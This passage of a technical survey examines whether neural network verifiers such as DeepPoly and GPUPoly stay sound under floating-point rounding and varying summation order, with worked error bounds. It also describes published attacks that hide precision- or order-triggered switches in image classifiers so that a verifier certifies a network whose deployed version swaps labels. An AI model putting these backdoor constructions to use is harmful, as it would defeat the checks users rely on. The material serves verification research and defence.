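s1 = [1 - 2δ, 1 + 2δ](h3 + h4) + [1 - δ, 1 + δ].

Subtracting s2 adds further error terms. The coefficient of h4, which cancelled exactly before, becomes [-4δ, 4δ], so back-substitution must use the third sign case. Since h4 is at most about 2, this term can lower the difference by 8δ, and the constant can lower it by another 2δ. The resulting lower bound is about 1 - 10δ, or 0.9999988, which is lower than both earlier values. Accounting for rounding therefore loosens the bound by about 10^-6.

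For this network, with a margin of 1, the missing error terms do not change the result. They matter if the margin is tiny or if large numbers cancel inside the network. In Murray's doctored network, for example, the numbers that cancel are near 10^6, and rounding a 32-bit number of that size can change it by about 0.03. An analyser that applies the printed rules in 64-bit floats would cancel the two large constants and widen each by only about 10^-10, which is far too little to cover the network's rounding error.

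### What the documentation settles

None of the formulas in Section 4.7 of the DeepPoly paper includes a rounding-error term, but Singh and colleagues may have implemented such terms anyway. They define the interval operations by reference to Miné's 2004 paper, which also contains the error terms, so a reader could take the reference to mean that DeepPoly adds them at every weighted sum.

The transformers are part of ETH Zurich's *ELINA*, a library of numerical domains that contains both the CPU and the GPU version of DeepPoly. In ERAN's documentation, ETH Zurich describes ERAN as "sound under floating point arithmetic", with one exception for an external solver, but does not name any error terms or state the number format, rounding mode or order of additions for which the claim holds. Neither the paper nor the documentation establishes which error terms the implementation adds, so finding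 out requires reading ELINA's source code.

The soundness claim excludes the solver's results in ERAN's RefineZono and RefinePoly modes, which use linear and integer programming to tighten the bounds from DeepZ and DeepPoly. FPPol had handled this problem for linear programs in 2008 with the Neumaier-Shcherbina correction, which adds a little interval arithmetic after each solver call.

Even if the implementation adds Miné's terms at every sum, the terms cover only one order of operations. In 2025, Szász and colleagues exploited this kind of dependence on how the arithmetic is done by building networks that detect the order and precision of the operations used to run them.

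## 2020 to 2024: what soundness costs in speed and precision

Accounting for rounding errors takes extra memory and arithmetic and widens every bound, so most neural network verifiers ignored them. Users had occasionally seen wrong answers from complete verifiers on large benchmarks. In 2020 and 2021, two groups showed how to produce such answers deliberately.

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify using images that it barely declared robust, and succeeded in 82 of 320 trials. They used two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR10, with 32 images for each, and ran both networks in five PyTorch implementations. The attack succeeded in 8 of 64 trials against matrix multiplication on a graphics processor, and in 32 of 64 against Winograd convolution, a faster algorithm with larger rounding errors. Many of the attacks failed because MIPVerify ran out of time before it had precisely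 located the boundary between robust and non-robust images. The attack succeeded in all 35 trials that started with a score margin below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of these, PyTorch already misclassified the starting image.

These images had to lie almost exactly on a decision boundary. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, removed that restriction by designing the network themselves. They added a hidden switch to an MNIST classifier, built around a neuron that computes 10^17 - 10^17 + 1. In 64-bit floats, the result is 1 if the 1 is added last, as in their network, and 0 if the 1 is added to one of the large numbers first. When the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the switch turns on and the network reports the next digit, so a 3 becomes a 4. MIPVerify missed the switch and found misclassified variants for 4.38% of the test images, the same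 figure as for the original network. The true figure was 100%, because the permitted perturbation of 0.1 could raise that pixel above the 0.05 threshold.

Some remedies need little extra computation, but they give no guarantee. A user could prove robustness for a perturbation of 0.1 and claim it only for 0.09999, but Jia and Rinard point out that nothing ensures this margin is large enough. Zombori and colleagues multiplied every weight by a random factor within 10^-9 of 1, which left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and permanently disabled the switch about half the time. In a run where the switch survived, MIPVerify detected it for 98.3% of the test images. However, they offer this only as a defence against their own attack and expect other attacks to appear. Urban and Miné conclude from practice in avionics, where the standard is already stricter, that a formal method should be automatic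 and sound, including for floating-point computations.

### Why GPUPoly needs twice the memory

Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, cite both attacks as a reason to account for rounding errors in GPUPoly, their version of DeepPoly for GPUs. They say that doing so doubles memory use, more than doubles the number of floating-point operations, and rules out the standard BLAS libraries for matrix arithmetic.

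All three costs arise in back-substitution, which takes most of the running time. GPUPoly processes a whole layer at once. It stores the current bounds in a matrix with a row for each neuron under analysis and a column for each neuron in an earlier layer. Multiplying this matrix by the earlier layer's weights expresses all the bounds in terms of neurons one layer closer to the input.

The memory doubles because each coefficient in the matrix of bounds is an interval, which takes two floats. The network's weights remain single numbers. For two layers of 65,536 neurons each, a full matrix of 32-bit coefficients would take 16 GiB, about the entire memory of the graphics processor in these tests, and a matrix of intervals would take 32 GiB. GPUPoly can process a large matrix a few rows at a time, so it can still run when the full matrix doesn't fit in memory, but using intervals halves the number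 of rows that fit at once.

The extra operations come from the arithmetic on these intervals. An ordinary matrix product multiplies a coefficient by a weight and adds the result to a running sum. For an interval [a, b] and a weight w, GPUPoly has to do the following:

1. Compute both aw and bw, and swap them if w is negative.
2. Add one product to the lower sum and the other to the upper sum, rounding the first down and the second up.
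3. Move the terms of each sum to the next float in the direction that widens the bound.

The first two steps double the work, and the third adds to it. Directed rounding covers only GPUPoly's own arithmetic. The third step is meant to cover the network's rounding, and Müller and colleagues cite Miné's 2004 paper for it. This step changes a normalised 32-bit number by between 2^-24 and 2^-23 of its size. The DeepPoly paper does not describe such a step. In a poster also titled *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Serre, Müller and colleagues state that GPUPoly's certificates cover rounding in both the analyser and the network. Whether the certificates cover every order of additions is a separate question.

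BLAS libraries are unsuitable because they compute one number per matrix entry and don't let the caller round two versions of it in opposite directions. Müller and colleagues therefore wrote their own multiply-add operation and built the matrix multiplication around it, giving up the years of tuning that chip makers have put into BLAS. Memory was another reason for custom code. Each neuron in a convolutional layer depends on only a small block of the previous layer, so most of the coefficients are zero. Versions of DeepPoly built on general-purpose libraries store those zeros and run out of memory at about 170,000 neurons.

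GPUPoly instead works out which block each neuron depends on and stores only those coefficients. In the paper's example, a neuron depends on 18 of the 50 neurons one layer back and on 32 of the 72 neurons two layers back. This saves more than half of the storage in both layers, enough to offset the extra storage that intervals need. In general, the number of operations grows as n²N³ for n layers of N neurons, and interval coefficients increase it only by a constant factor.

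### Networks with up to a million neurons

The table shows some of GPUPoly's results on a Tesla V100 graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. The percentages refer to images that the network classifies correctly. "PGD" stands for projected gradient descent, a training method that uses the most damaging perturbations an attack can find. DiffAI trains networks so that their robustness is easy to prove.

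| Images | Network | Neurons | Training | Perturbation | Verified | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 6 × 500 | 3,010 | normal | 8/255 | 74% | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST | ConvSuper | 88,000 | normal | 8/255 | 90% | 266 ms |
| CIFAR10 | ConvLarge | 230,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 61% | 4.54 ms |
| CIFAR10 | ResNetTiny | 311,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 85% | 11.7 s |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 558,000 | PGD | 1/500 | 79% | 397 s |
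| CIFAR10 | ResNet18 | 558,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 72% | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR10 | ResNet34 | 967,000 | DiffAI | 8/255 | 64% | 34.5 ms |

The training method affects running time far more than a factor of two for rounding does. The ResNet18 network trained with PGD takes over 20,000 times longer to verify than the same-sized one trained with DiffAI, even though its perturbation is much smaller. GPUPoly first computes rough ranges with plain intervals and skips back-substitution for every neuron whose sign those ranges already determine. In networks trained with DiffAI, it can usually skip nearly all neurons, but when it can't, a single image can take orders of magnitude longer than the median. Networks trained with DiffAI are also much less accurate. The DiffAI version of ResNet18 classifies 37% of the test images correctly, compared with 82% for the PGD version.

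On six networks, GPUPoly verified as many properties as DeepPoly running on a 14-core processor. The median times imply that GPUPoly was between about 900 and 68,000 times faster, although the paper's text gives only "up to 250x" for normally trained networks. According to the poster, GPUPoly is no faster than DeepPoly on networks trained with PGD. Both analysers are presented as sound under rounding, so these comparisons do not show how much speed or precision is lost by accounting for it.

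### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run GPUPoly, ERAN or PyRAT on the same networks with rounding protection on and then off, although this is the obvious experiment.

Müller and colleagues compare GPUPoly with CROWN-IBP, which does not account for rounding. On the 6 × 500 MNIST network, CROWN-IBP took 0.13 ms per image and GPUPoly 9.06 ms, a factor of 70. But GPUPoly proved 7,291 of the 9,844 properties, while CROWN-IBP proved none. CROWN-IBP is faster mainly because it uses plain intervals for the hidden layers and back-substitutes only from the output, so most of the speed difference is unrelated to rounding.

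A fairer comparison would be with the full version of CROWN, which has the same precision as DeepPoly and also ignores rounding. Müller and colleagues left it out because its GPU version ran out of memory on most of their networks. Even on the networks that fit in memory, the comparison would partly measure how well each program handles sparse matrices.

PyRAT, which the French research organisation CEA has been developing since 2019, lets users turn off its sound mode for a faster analysis. In *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) explain that the sound mode chooses the most pessimistic rounding for each operation, so that the computed range contains the exact real result. This is theoretical soundness, which does not cover the network's own rounding. Lemesle and colleagues give no figure for the speedup when they describe the mode.

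PyRAT's sound mode also runs only on CPUs. Giving up the GPU could easily slow the analysis more than the extra arithmetic does. GPUPoly stays sound on a GPU, but only because its developers wrote their own matrix routines.

According to Zombori and colleagues, the developers of the complete verifiers Reluplex and nnenum both gave efficiency as their reason for using floating-point arithmetic without protection against rounding errors. This shows that they expected protection to slow their verifiers significantly, but it doesn't measure the slowdown. Judging by operation counts alone, back-substitution should take somewhat more than twice as long with protection, and giving up BLAS should slow it further.

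### DeepZ against Fast-Lin

A 2018 comparison comes closer to isolating the effect of rounding on precision. Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ against Fast-Lin, which ignores rounding, on the first 100 MNIST test images, using the network with 610 hidden units and perturbations from 0.005 to 0.030. DeepZ verified the same share of properties as Fast-Lin and was up to 2.5 times faster.

DeepZ and Fast-Lin would compute the same bounds in exact arithmetic, so any difference in their precision should come from rounding. When a ReLU's input can take either sign, both methods enclose its graph between the same two parallel lines. DeepZ writes the output as y = λx + μ + μ·ε. If a later expression contains cy and c is positive, this term is largest at ε = 1, where it equals c(λx + 2μ) and y is on the upper line. If c is negative, the term is largest at ε = -1, where it equals cλx and y is on the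 lower line. Fast-Lin works backwards through the layers and substitutes the same line for y in each case.

However, the test could only have detected a large difference. With 100 images, the smallest visible change is one percentage point. Suppose the computed lower bounds on the score differences are spread evenly over a range of 10. Loosening each bound by 0.001 would then result in 0.01 fewer verified images on average, and each bound would have to loosen by about 0.1 to result in one fewer. The result rules out a heavy loss of precision on this network, but the network is small, and bounds can behave differently in deeper ones.

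Comparing the running times of DeepZ and Fast-Lin shows little about how much sound rounding slows DeepZ, because the two programs share no code and use different algorithms. DeepZ's interval coefficients require roughly twice the arithmetic for each coefficient, but it passes its forms forward through the network once, whereas Fast-Lin has to work backwards. A faster algorithm can more than make up for the extra arithmetic.

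### One neuron with 1,000 inputs

A rough calculation shows how the two sources of imprecision compare. Suppose a neuron adds 1,000 products from left to right in 32-bit floats, where every input is about 0.5 and each weight is randomly 0.03 or -0.03. The absolute values of the products then add up to about 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.5 = 15.

Under Miné's rules, each operation a product passes through adds a relative error of up to 2^-23. The first product passes through 1,000 operations and the last through 2, so the average is about 500. The rounding allowance is therefore about 15 × 500 × 2^-23, or 0.0009, on either side of the exact sum.

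If each input can change by up to p, the exact sum can change by up to r = 1,000 × 0.03 × p = 30p in either direction. Suppose the sum ranges from -r to r. The ReLU's output then ranges from 0 to r, but DeepZ's lines put it between -r/2 and r, so the relaxation error adds r/2, or 15p, to the width of the output range. Rounding raises r by 0.0009, which widens DeepZ's 1.5r range by about 0.0014.

| Perturbation p | Added by relaxation | Added by rounding | Ratio |
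|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.0014 | about 320 |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.0014 | about 110 |
| 0.002 | 0.03 | 0.0014 | about 22 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0015 | 0.0013 | about 1 |

Relaxation loses more precision than rounding does at the perturbations researchers usually test, such as the 0.002 (1/500) that Müller and colleagues used for their PGD networks and 0.03, the largest in the Fast-Lin comparison. The two losses are equal at a perturbation of around 0.0001.

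The rounding allowance is far larger than a network's usual rounding error. If the terms have random signs, the running sum mostly stays below 1, where rounding to nearest gives each addition an error of at most 2^-25. If these errors are independent, their total is usually below 10^-6, about a thousandth of the allowance. The analyser can't use this smaller figure because its bound must hold for the worst combination of inputs and rounding errors.

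### When rounding dominates

Relaxation error can accidentally prevent false proofs caused by rounding. Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN on their MNIST images. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original images, but for none of the dimmed versions that MIPVerify only just accepted. Its bounds were too loose to prove robustness for images so close to the boundary, so its own rounding could not produce a false proof for them.

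This margin disappears when the sign of every neuron is settled, because the linear bounds are then exact. Jia and Rinard built a small network with this property. The bias of the last hidden neuron makes its largest possible input exactly 0, so the neuron always outputs 0 in real arithmetic. The network's two scores are this output and the constant 10^-7, so the second label should always win. CROWN certified the network as robust, but rounding can push the neuron's output above 10^-7. Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed the label in all five PyTorch implementations. They noted that multiplying the scores by 10^7 and limiting them to between -2 and 2 would make the scores look ordinary.

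More commonly, a network has a few undecided neurons and many settled ones. Only the undecided neurons add relaxation error, but almost every neuron adds rounding error, which can build up in a deep network.

Depth also increases the share of rounding error, because noise symbols can cancel but interval widths, which have no sign, cannot. Suppose a neuron feeds 1,000 active neurons, which all feed one neuron in the next layer, again with weights of ±0.03. Each of the 1,000 paths multiplies the first neuron's value by ±0.0009. With random signs, these factors typically add up to about 0.03 in absolute value, so a noise symbol from the first neuron reaches the last at about 3% of its original size. An interval width reaches it at 90%, because all 1,000 contributions add up. DeepPoly avoids much of this loss by adding up the paths before it inserts the first neuron's bound, so the width of that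 bound counts only once.

The rounding allowance depends heavily on the number format. In 64-bit floats, the allowance for the 1,000-input neuron shrinks to about 2 × 10^-12. If a network did all its arithmetic in 16-bit floats with u = 2^-11, the allowance would be at least 7 on either side, too wide for any useful proof when a perturbation of 0.01 moves the sum by only 0.3. Hardware that multiplies 16-bit numbers often keeps the running sum in 32 bits, which makes the allowance much smaller, but the analyser has to account for this. Jia and Rinard warn that Winograd convolution or Bfloat16, an even coarser 16-bit format, would either invalidate the guarantee of an analyser like DeepPoly or require changes to the analyser. They suggest that developers state which implementations their results cover.

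Cancelling large numbers has a similar effect even in 64-bit floats. In the network that Zombori and colleagues built, the switch neuron's output should lie between 0 and 1, but subtracting two numbers near 10^17 adds an error term of about 44 under Miné's rules. An analyser that includes this term could not determine whether the switch is on, so it could not prove robustness. The loss of precision is useful here because the network isn't robust, so any proof of robustness would be wrong.

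Zombori and colleagues also tried their attack on other verifiers. ReluVal, which uses intervals with outward rounding, correctly found the error in a small version of the network, although they noticed flaws in its rounding that another attack might exploit. They also ran ERAN's RefinePoly mode, which combines DeepPoly with an integer-programming solver. RefinePoly proved 928 of 980 images robust without the switch, but with it gave no verdict for 947 and wrongly declared the other 33 safe. ERAN's documentation excludes the solver from its claim of floating-point soundness, so the solver may well have caused the 33 errors, but Zombori and colleagues did not test DeepPoly without the solver.

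## 2025: does the proof survive another order of summation?

Zombori and colleagues got their false proofs from a complete verifier's solver. Szász and colleagues argue that even a verifier that makes no arithmetic errors can approve an unsafe network, because it bounds the output the network would have in exact arithmetic, while users run the network in floating point.

They count an input as safe if every score difference that the deployed network can produce for it is at least 0. Rounding can make this result differ from the exact network's in either direction. It may push a small positive difference below 0, so that only the exact network passes, or raise a slightly negative one to 0, so that only the deployed network passes.

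An existing method for this problem is complete but not sound. It searches for counterexamples by running the deployed network and returns "robust" if it finds none. It approves every robust network, because a robust network has no counterexamples, but it can also approve a network that isn't robust if the search misses a counterexample.

### Three numbers are enough

Szász and colleagues base their proofs on a sum of constants that the number format can represent exactly. Only the *expression tree* can then vary, meaning the choice of which two numbers the machine adds at each step. If an analysis fails for such a sum, it also fails for networks that contain one.

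Szász (2026), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, gives a small case in 64-bit floats:

| Expression tree | 64-bit result | Exact value | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2^53 + 1) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 2^53) + 1 | 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53, 2^53 + 4] |
| (1 + 1) + 2^53 | 2^53 + 2 | 2^53 + 2 | [2^53 + 2, 2^53 + 2] |

Just above 2^53, neighbouring 64-bit floats are 2 apart. In the first two trees, adding each 1 gives a value midway between two floats, which rounds back to 2^53. The third tree adds the two 1s first, so every step is exact and the interval contains only 2^53 + 2. An analyser that uses the third tree therefore excludes the 2^53 that a machine returns with either of the others. Its interval also excludes the results of the first two trees in the other rounding modes, which are 2^53 when rounding down or towards zero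 and 2^53 + 4 when rounding up.

Szász and colleagues prove in general that if the environment allows every expression tree and uses IEEE 754 floats with any fixed rounding mode, then for some input and some tree the interval does not contain every possible output. They also prove that the lower bound is valid for all orders if the analyser uses the tree with the smallest floating-point result, and the upper bound is valid if it uses the tree with the largest. In a deterministic environment, the network has only one tree, which therefore gives both the smallest and the largest result.

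Numerical libraries seldom document their order of summation, and the order can change with the processor or the length of the sum. An engineer can often infer the order by running sums like those in the table through the library and checking which terms disappear, but the result holds only for the configurations tested.

When the order is not fixed, an analyser has to find the two extreme trees to compute the tightest possible bounds. There are 1 × 3 × 5 × ... × (2n - 3) trees for n numbers, or 3 trees for three numbers and 34,459,425 for ten. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute than theoretical soundness, although they offer NP-hardness only as a hypothesis. Even if the hypothesis is true, a verifier can still be sound with wider bounds, which do not require finding the extreme trees.

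### Zonotopes and polyhedra

An example with the same three numbers shows that the paper's argument extends to symbolic methods such as affine arithmetic. Affine arithmetic adds a noise term whenever the analyser's own calculation rounds. Computing (1 + 1) + 2^53 involves no rounding, so no noise term is added and the zonotope is the single point 2^53 + 2. DeepPoly's published rules give the same point, because directed rounding leaves exact results unchanged.

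Using the network's own order is not enough for these domains either. Suppose x is 2^24, one 32-bit neuron computes y = x + 1, and the next computes y - x. The machine returns 0, and interval analysis in the same order gives [0, 2]. Back-substitution and zonotopes cancel x and give exactly 1. GPUPoly calculates a candidate bound at each step of back-substitution and keeps the tightest. An analyser that works this way would even replace the valid lower bound of 0 with the invalid bound of 1, unless it had added an error term for the rounding of y.

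Szász and colleagues attribute the problem to non-associativity and the randomness of the environment, not to rounding error. But the order of summation matters only because individual additions round, so an error bound that held for every order would cover both rounding error and changes in order.

### Backdoors triggered by the environment

To test actual verifiers, Szász and colleagues built classifiers with hidden detectors. One type detects precision by computing 2^24 + 1 - 2^24, which is 0 in 32-bit floats and 1 in 64-bit floats. The other detects the order of summation, using sums like those in the table.

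A few ReLU neurons can turn such a detector into a switch. Let d be the detector's output, and let a and b be the scores from two different classifiers, both between 0 and K. Then

ReLU(a - K·d) + ReLU(b - K·(1 - d))

equals b when d is 1 and a when d is 0. Suppose that b comes from an honest classifier and a from one that swaps the labels. A verifier that analyses the detector in 64-bit floats gets d = 1 exactly, so its bounds cover only the honest classifier, and on a 32-bit machine the other classifier runs. If the verifier instead follows the detector in 32-bit interval arithmetic, it gets d between 0 and 2 and can't rule out the malicious branch. It then probably fails to prove robustness, which is the right outcome.

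Zombori and colleagues had used a bright pixel to turn on their switch. Here the environment turns it on, so the deployed network can flip its predictions for most inputs while the exact network behaves well on all of them. Szász and colleagues tested several well-known verifiers that are theoretically sound, though not GPUPoly, and every one failed to bound the outputs of the deployed backdoored networks correctly.

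This is strong evidence against the claim that these verifiers cover every deployment, since a single counterexample is enough. It doesn't show how often a proof fails for an ordinary network, because the attacker chooses the weights and has to know quite a lot about the environment. Szász and colleagues do cite one result that needs no backdoor, in which Shanmugavelu and colleagues produced adversarial inputs just by reordering operations that would be associative on the reals.

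### 1,024 small terms and a 1

The detectors use very large numbers, but a long sum of ordinary numbers can have the same problem. An example is the sum of 1 and 1,024 terms of 2^-25 (about 3 × 10^-8 each), computed in 32-bit floats with rounding to nearest.

1. If the machine adds the small terms first, every partial sum is a small multiple of 2^-25 and therefore a float. The total is 1,024 × 2^-25 = 2^-15. Adding 1 gives 1 + 2^-15, which is also a float, so nothing rounds at any point.
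2. If the machine starts from 1, the next float up is 1 + 2^-23. Adding 2^-25 moves the sum only a quarter of the way there, so the result rounds back to 1. This happens 1,024 times, and the final result is 1.

The results differ by 2^-15, about 3 × 10^-5, which changes a label only when the two best scores are nearly tied. Multiplying every number by 2^20 turns the small terms into 0.03125 and the 1 into 1,048,576, and the results then differ by 32. These are the magnitudes in Murray's doctored network.

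For the first order, directed rounding alone gives the single point 1 + 2^-15. Miné's error terms widen it slightly, because each addition contributes up to 2^-23 times the sum of its two operands' absolute values. The 1,023 additions among the small terms contribute about 2^-29 in total, the last addition contributes just over 2^-23, and the underflow terms are negligible. The resulting interval extends about 1.2 × 10^-7 on either side of 1 + 2^-15, so its lower bound is about 1.0000304. The second result, 1, is below the exact sum by about 250 times that margin.

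For the second order, the running total is at least 1 in all 1,024 additions, so Miné's terms allow an error of about 1,024 × 2^-23 = 2^-13, or 1.2 × 10^-4. The resulting interval contains both sums. His Theorem 1 still holds, since it covers one expression tree at a time.

### GPUPoly's claim

Müller and colleagues go further, claiming that a sound analysis should contain all results possible under different rounding modes and execution orders, and that GPUPoly achieves this. To cover the execution orders, they rely on moving each term of a sum to the next float, citing Miné for this step.

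The method works on the example that Müller and colleagues give in their poster, the sum 2^-24 + 1 - 1. In 32-bit floats, the result is 0 if the machine adds from left to right and 2^-24 if it subtracts 1 from 1 first. For the lower bound, the method lowers the three terms to 2^-24 - 2^-48, 1 - 2^-24 and -1 - 2^-23. They add up to slightly less than -2^-23, so the interval contains both 0 and 2^-24.

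Moving each term to the next float does not, in general, cover the rounding error of a long sum. The move changes a term by at least u times its absolute value, where u is the unit roundoff. That covers the error of one addition rounded to nearest, which is at most u times the sum of the operands' absolute values. But in a sum of n terms, a large term that comes first goes through n - 1 additions, and each of them can round.

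Here is the example under GPUPoly's rule, in 32-bit floats:

| GPUPoly's own order | Lower bound | Upper bound | Contains 1? |
|---|---|---|---|
| small terms first | 1 + 2^-15 - 2^-23 | 1 + 2^-15 + 2^-22 | no |
| starting from 1 | 1 - 2^-24 | 1 + 1,025 × 2^-23 | yes |

In the second row, most of the width comes from directed rounding, which moves the upper sum up by one float at each of the 1,024 additions. So whether GPUPoly's interval covers the other order depends on the order in which GPUPoly adds. The extra step was supposed to remove this dependence. GPUPoly can also run in 64-bit floats, which are spaced so closely that the interval excludes 1 in both orders.

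Because of back-substitution, GPUPoly's lower bound can exceed the deployed network's output whatever order GPUPoly adds in. One example is a network with one input x, fixed at 1, and 1,024 hidden neurons without biases that each compute ReLU(2^-25·x). The output neuron adds their values and a bias of 1. The deployed network returns 1 if it starts with the bias. GPUPoly replaces each hidden neuron by 2^-25·x and adds the 1,024 coefficients into one, which is 2^-15 up to an error below 2^-28, whatever the order. This leaves two terms, 2^-15·x and 1. Moving each to the next float lowers the bound by no more than about 2^-23, so the lower bound stays above 1. An earlier candidate bound may have been low enough, but GPUPoly keeps the tightest.

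This holds even if "terms" is read to include the running total. If GPUPoly also moved that total to the next float before each addition, the coefficient of x would still be accurate to about 2^-28, because the total is tiny. Merging the coefficients discards the information that 1,024 additions might have been rounded with a 1 in the sum.

The method fails the test as described. The code could still pass, for instance if it moves terms by more than one float in long sums, or if it adds a separate error for each neuron before back-substitution. The paper and the poster each describe the step in about a sentence, which isn't enough to determine what the implementation in ELINA does. A quick check would be to run GPUPoly on the two-layer network above with x fixed at 1. If it reports a lower bound above 1 for the output, the claim is false for the code as well.

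The reference to Miné may explain how the claim arose. Miné writes that any summation order is sound, but he means the order in which the analyser evaluates a finished linear form. The error terms in that form already reflect the order in which the program sums.

### A bound that holds for every order

There is a natural reply to all this. Numerical analysts have long had an error bound for sums that doesn't mention the order at all. Any way of adding n numbers takes n - 1 additions, so each number passes through at most n - 1 of them. Each addition multiplies its exact result by a factor 1 + d, where |d| ≤ u. The machine's result is therefore

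x1·(1 + t1) + x2·(1 + t2) + ... + xn·(1 + tn),

where each 1 + ti is a product of at most n - 1 such factors. If (n - 1)u is less than 1, each |ti| is at most

g = (n - 1)u / (1 - (n - 1)u),

because (1 + u)^(n-1) is at most e^((n-1)u), which is at most 1/(1 - (n - 1)u). The error of the whole sum is then at most g × (|x1| + ... + |xn|), for every expression tree. The derivation assumes rounding to nearest and no overflow. For the other rounding modes, 2u replaces u. Underflow needs no extra term for additions.

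In the example, n is 1,025 and (n - 1)u is 2^-14, so g is about 6.1 × 10^-5. The absolute values add up to 1 + 2^-15. The bound puts every possible result between 0.9999695 and 1.0000916, a range that includes both actual results, 1 and 1 + 2^-15. The larger of their errors, 2^-15, is half the error bound.

The bound also covers the order detector in the table. With n = 3 and u = 2^-53, it allows an error of slightly more than 2 on either side of 2^53 + 2, so the interval contains 2^53.

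A verifier would apply the bound to each neuron separately. It would write the neuron's computed sum as the exact weighted sum of its computed inputs plus an error e, bound |e| using each input's largest possible absolute value, and add that bound to the constants in the neuron's linear bounds. All later algebra is over the real numbers, so back-substitution is valid. In the two-layer network, the error bound for the output neuron is 6.1 × 10^-5. It remains when the coefficients merge, which gives a correct lower bound of about 0.99997. This is Miné's construction with an error term that no longer depends on the expression tree.

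This adds little computing time. Each neuron needs one extra sum of absolute values, so a layer of N neurons needs about N² extra operations, compared with N³ for one step of back-substitution.

The same kind of estimate could even reduce GPUPoly's drawbacks, which include doing without the standard BLAS routines for matrix arithmetic. Rump's *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (2011) encloses matrix products using optimised BLAS routines and error estimates that are available before the calculation starts. Its methods almost never have to switch the rounding mode and are much faster than the classical interval method. Sound rounding by itself therefore doesn't rule out BLAS, though GPUPoly would still need custom code for its sparse matrices.

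The loss of precision is also modest in 32-bit floats. For 1,000 terms, g is about 6 × 10^-5, so the allowance is 0.006% of the sum of absolute values. The neuron from the previous section has 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 15. Computing each product adds one rounding, which raises n - 1 to n, so the allowance is 15 × 1,000 × 2^-24, or about 0.0009. Miné's rules gave the same figure for the left-to-right order, because they allow twice as much error per operation but apply it to only about 500 operations per product on average. An order-independent bound that also covers every rounding mode would be twice as large, 0.0018.

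The verifier could use a much smaller rounding allowance if it knew that the hardware summed in a balanced tree, which adds numbers in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on. Each of 1,000 products would then pass through only 10 additions, and the allowance would be about 0.00001. Without any information about the hardware, the verifier has to use an allowance some 90 times larger in every neuron.

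Lower precision is a more serious problem:

| Format of the running sum | u | g for 1,000 terms | Bound becomes vacuous at about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64-bit float | 2^-53 | 1.1 × 10^-13 | 9 × 10^15 terms |
| 32-bit float | 2^-24 | 0.00006 | 16.8 million terms |
| 16-bit float | 2^-11 | 0.95 | 2,048 terms |
| bfloat16 | 2^-8 | none | 256 terms |

In the last column, (n - 1)u reaches 1 and the formula gives no bound. The bound is already nearly useless when (n - 1)u is 1/2, because g is then 1 and the formula guarantees only that a computed sum of positive numbers lies between 0 and twice its true value. This happens at 1,025 terms in 16-bit floats and at 129 in bfloat16.

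The formula's wide bound partly reflects real differences between summation orders. When 1s are added one after another in float16, the total stops growing at 2,048, because 2,049 lies midway between two floats and rounds back down. Adding 4,096 ones this way therefore gives 2,048, while adding them in pairs gives the right answer. In bfloat16, the one-by-one total stops at 256. When the order is unknown and the running sum has so few bits, no analysis can give a tight bound, because the possible results are that far apart. Keeping the running sum in 32 bits avoids this. So does fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues mention as a possible route to practical soundness. Fixed-point numbers are scaled integers, and adding them is associative as long as nothing overflows.

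By February 2026, Szász and his colleagues had built a verifier for non-associative sums. Szász reports that it has an interval version and a symbolic version, and that it is the only verifier able to bound these backdoors. The work was still being prepared for publication, so there was no published evidence to check his claim against. The calculation for the order detector suggests that any verifier that adds the classical bound at every neuron should also be able to bound them. Such a verifier would then fail to prove the doctored network robust.

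### What every order still leaves out

The classical bound covers every order of adding a given list of numbers. Some differences between environments are of another kind.

Whether a sum overflows can depend on the order of summation. In 16-bit floats, whose largest value is 65,504, the sum 40,000 + 40,000 - 40,000 overflows to infinity from left to right, but gives 40,000 if the subtraction comes first. A verifier can rule out overflow for all orders at once by checking that the sum of absolute values, multiplied by 1 + g, is below the largest float.

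A product can also underflow, which adds a tiny absolute error for each term, and this error is larger on processors that replace subnormal numbers with 0. If someone converts the network to a shorter format before deployment, the stored weights may differ from the ones that were verified. The same scheme can cover all of these with extra error terms, provided that the verifier is configured to include them.

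Fast convolution algorithms don't fit. Szász and colleagues list optimisations during convolution among the reasons why platforms return different outputs. Winograd convolution, which Jia and Rinard had already found easier to attack, saves multiplications by computing different products. For three weights g0, g1, g2 and four inputs x0 to x3, a convolution needs the two outputs

y0 = x0·g0 + x1·g1 + x2·g2 and y1 = x1·g0 + x2·g1 + x3·g2,

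which takes six multiplications. Winograd's method uses four:

- m1 = (x0 - x2)·g0
- m2 = (x1 + x2)·(g0 + g1 + g2)/2
- m3 = (x2 - x1)·(g0 - g1 + g2)/2
- m4 = (x1 - x3)·g2

Then y0 = m1 + m2 + m3 and y1 = m2 - m3 - m4. In real arithmetic, these equal the direct formula's outputs. Let g0 = 1 and g1 = g2 = 0, so that y0 = x0, and let x0 = 1, x1 = 0 and x2 = 2^25. The direct formula adds 1, 0 and 0, which gives 1 in any order, and the order-independent bound allows an error of less than 2 × 10^-7. But in 32-bit floats, Winograd's x0 - x2 is 1 - 2^25, which rounds to -2^25. Since m2 and m3 are both 2^24, the method returns y0 = 0.

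The bound fails because x2 has a weight of 0 in the direct formula, so it adds nothing to the sum of absolute values, whereas Winograd's method adds x2 in and relies on cancelling it later. A sound allowance would have to account for the algorithm's own intermediate sums, which combine inputs and weights in ways that don't appear in the network's definition. The verifier would need to know which algorithm the library uses for each layer, and this may vary with layer size.

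## 2025 and 2026: bounding the rounding error separately, or modelling the code

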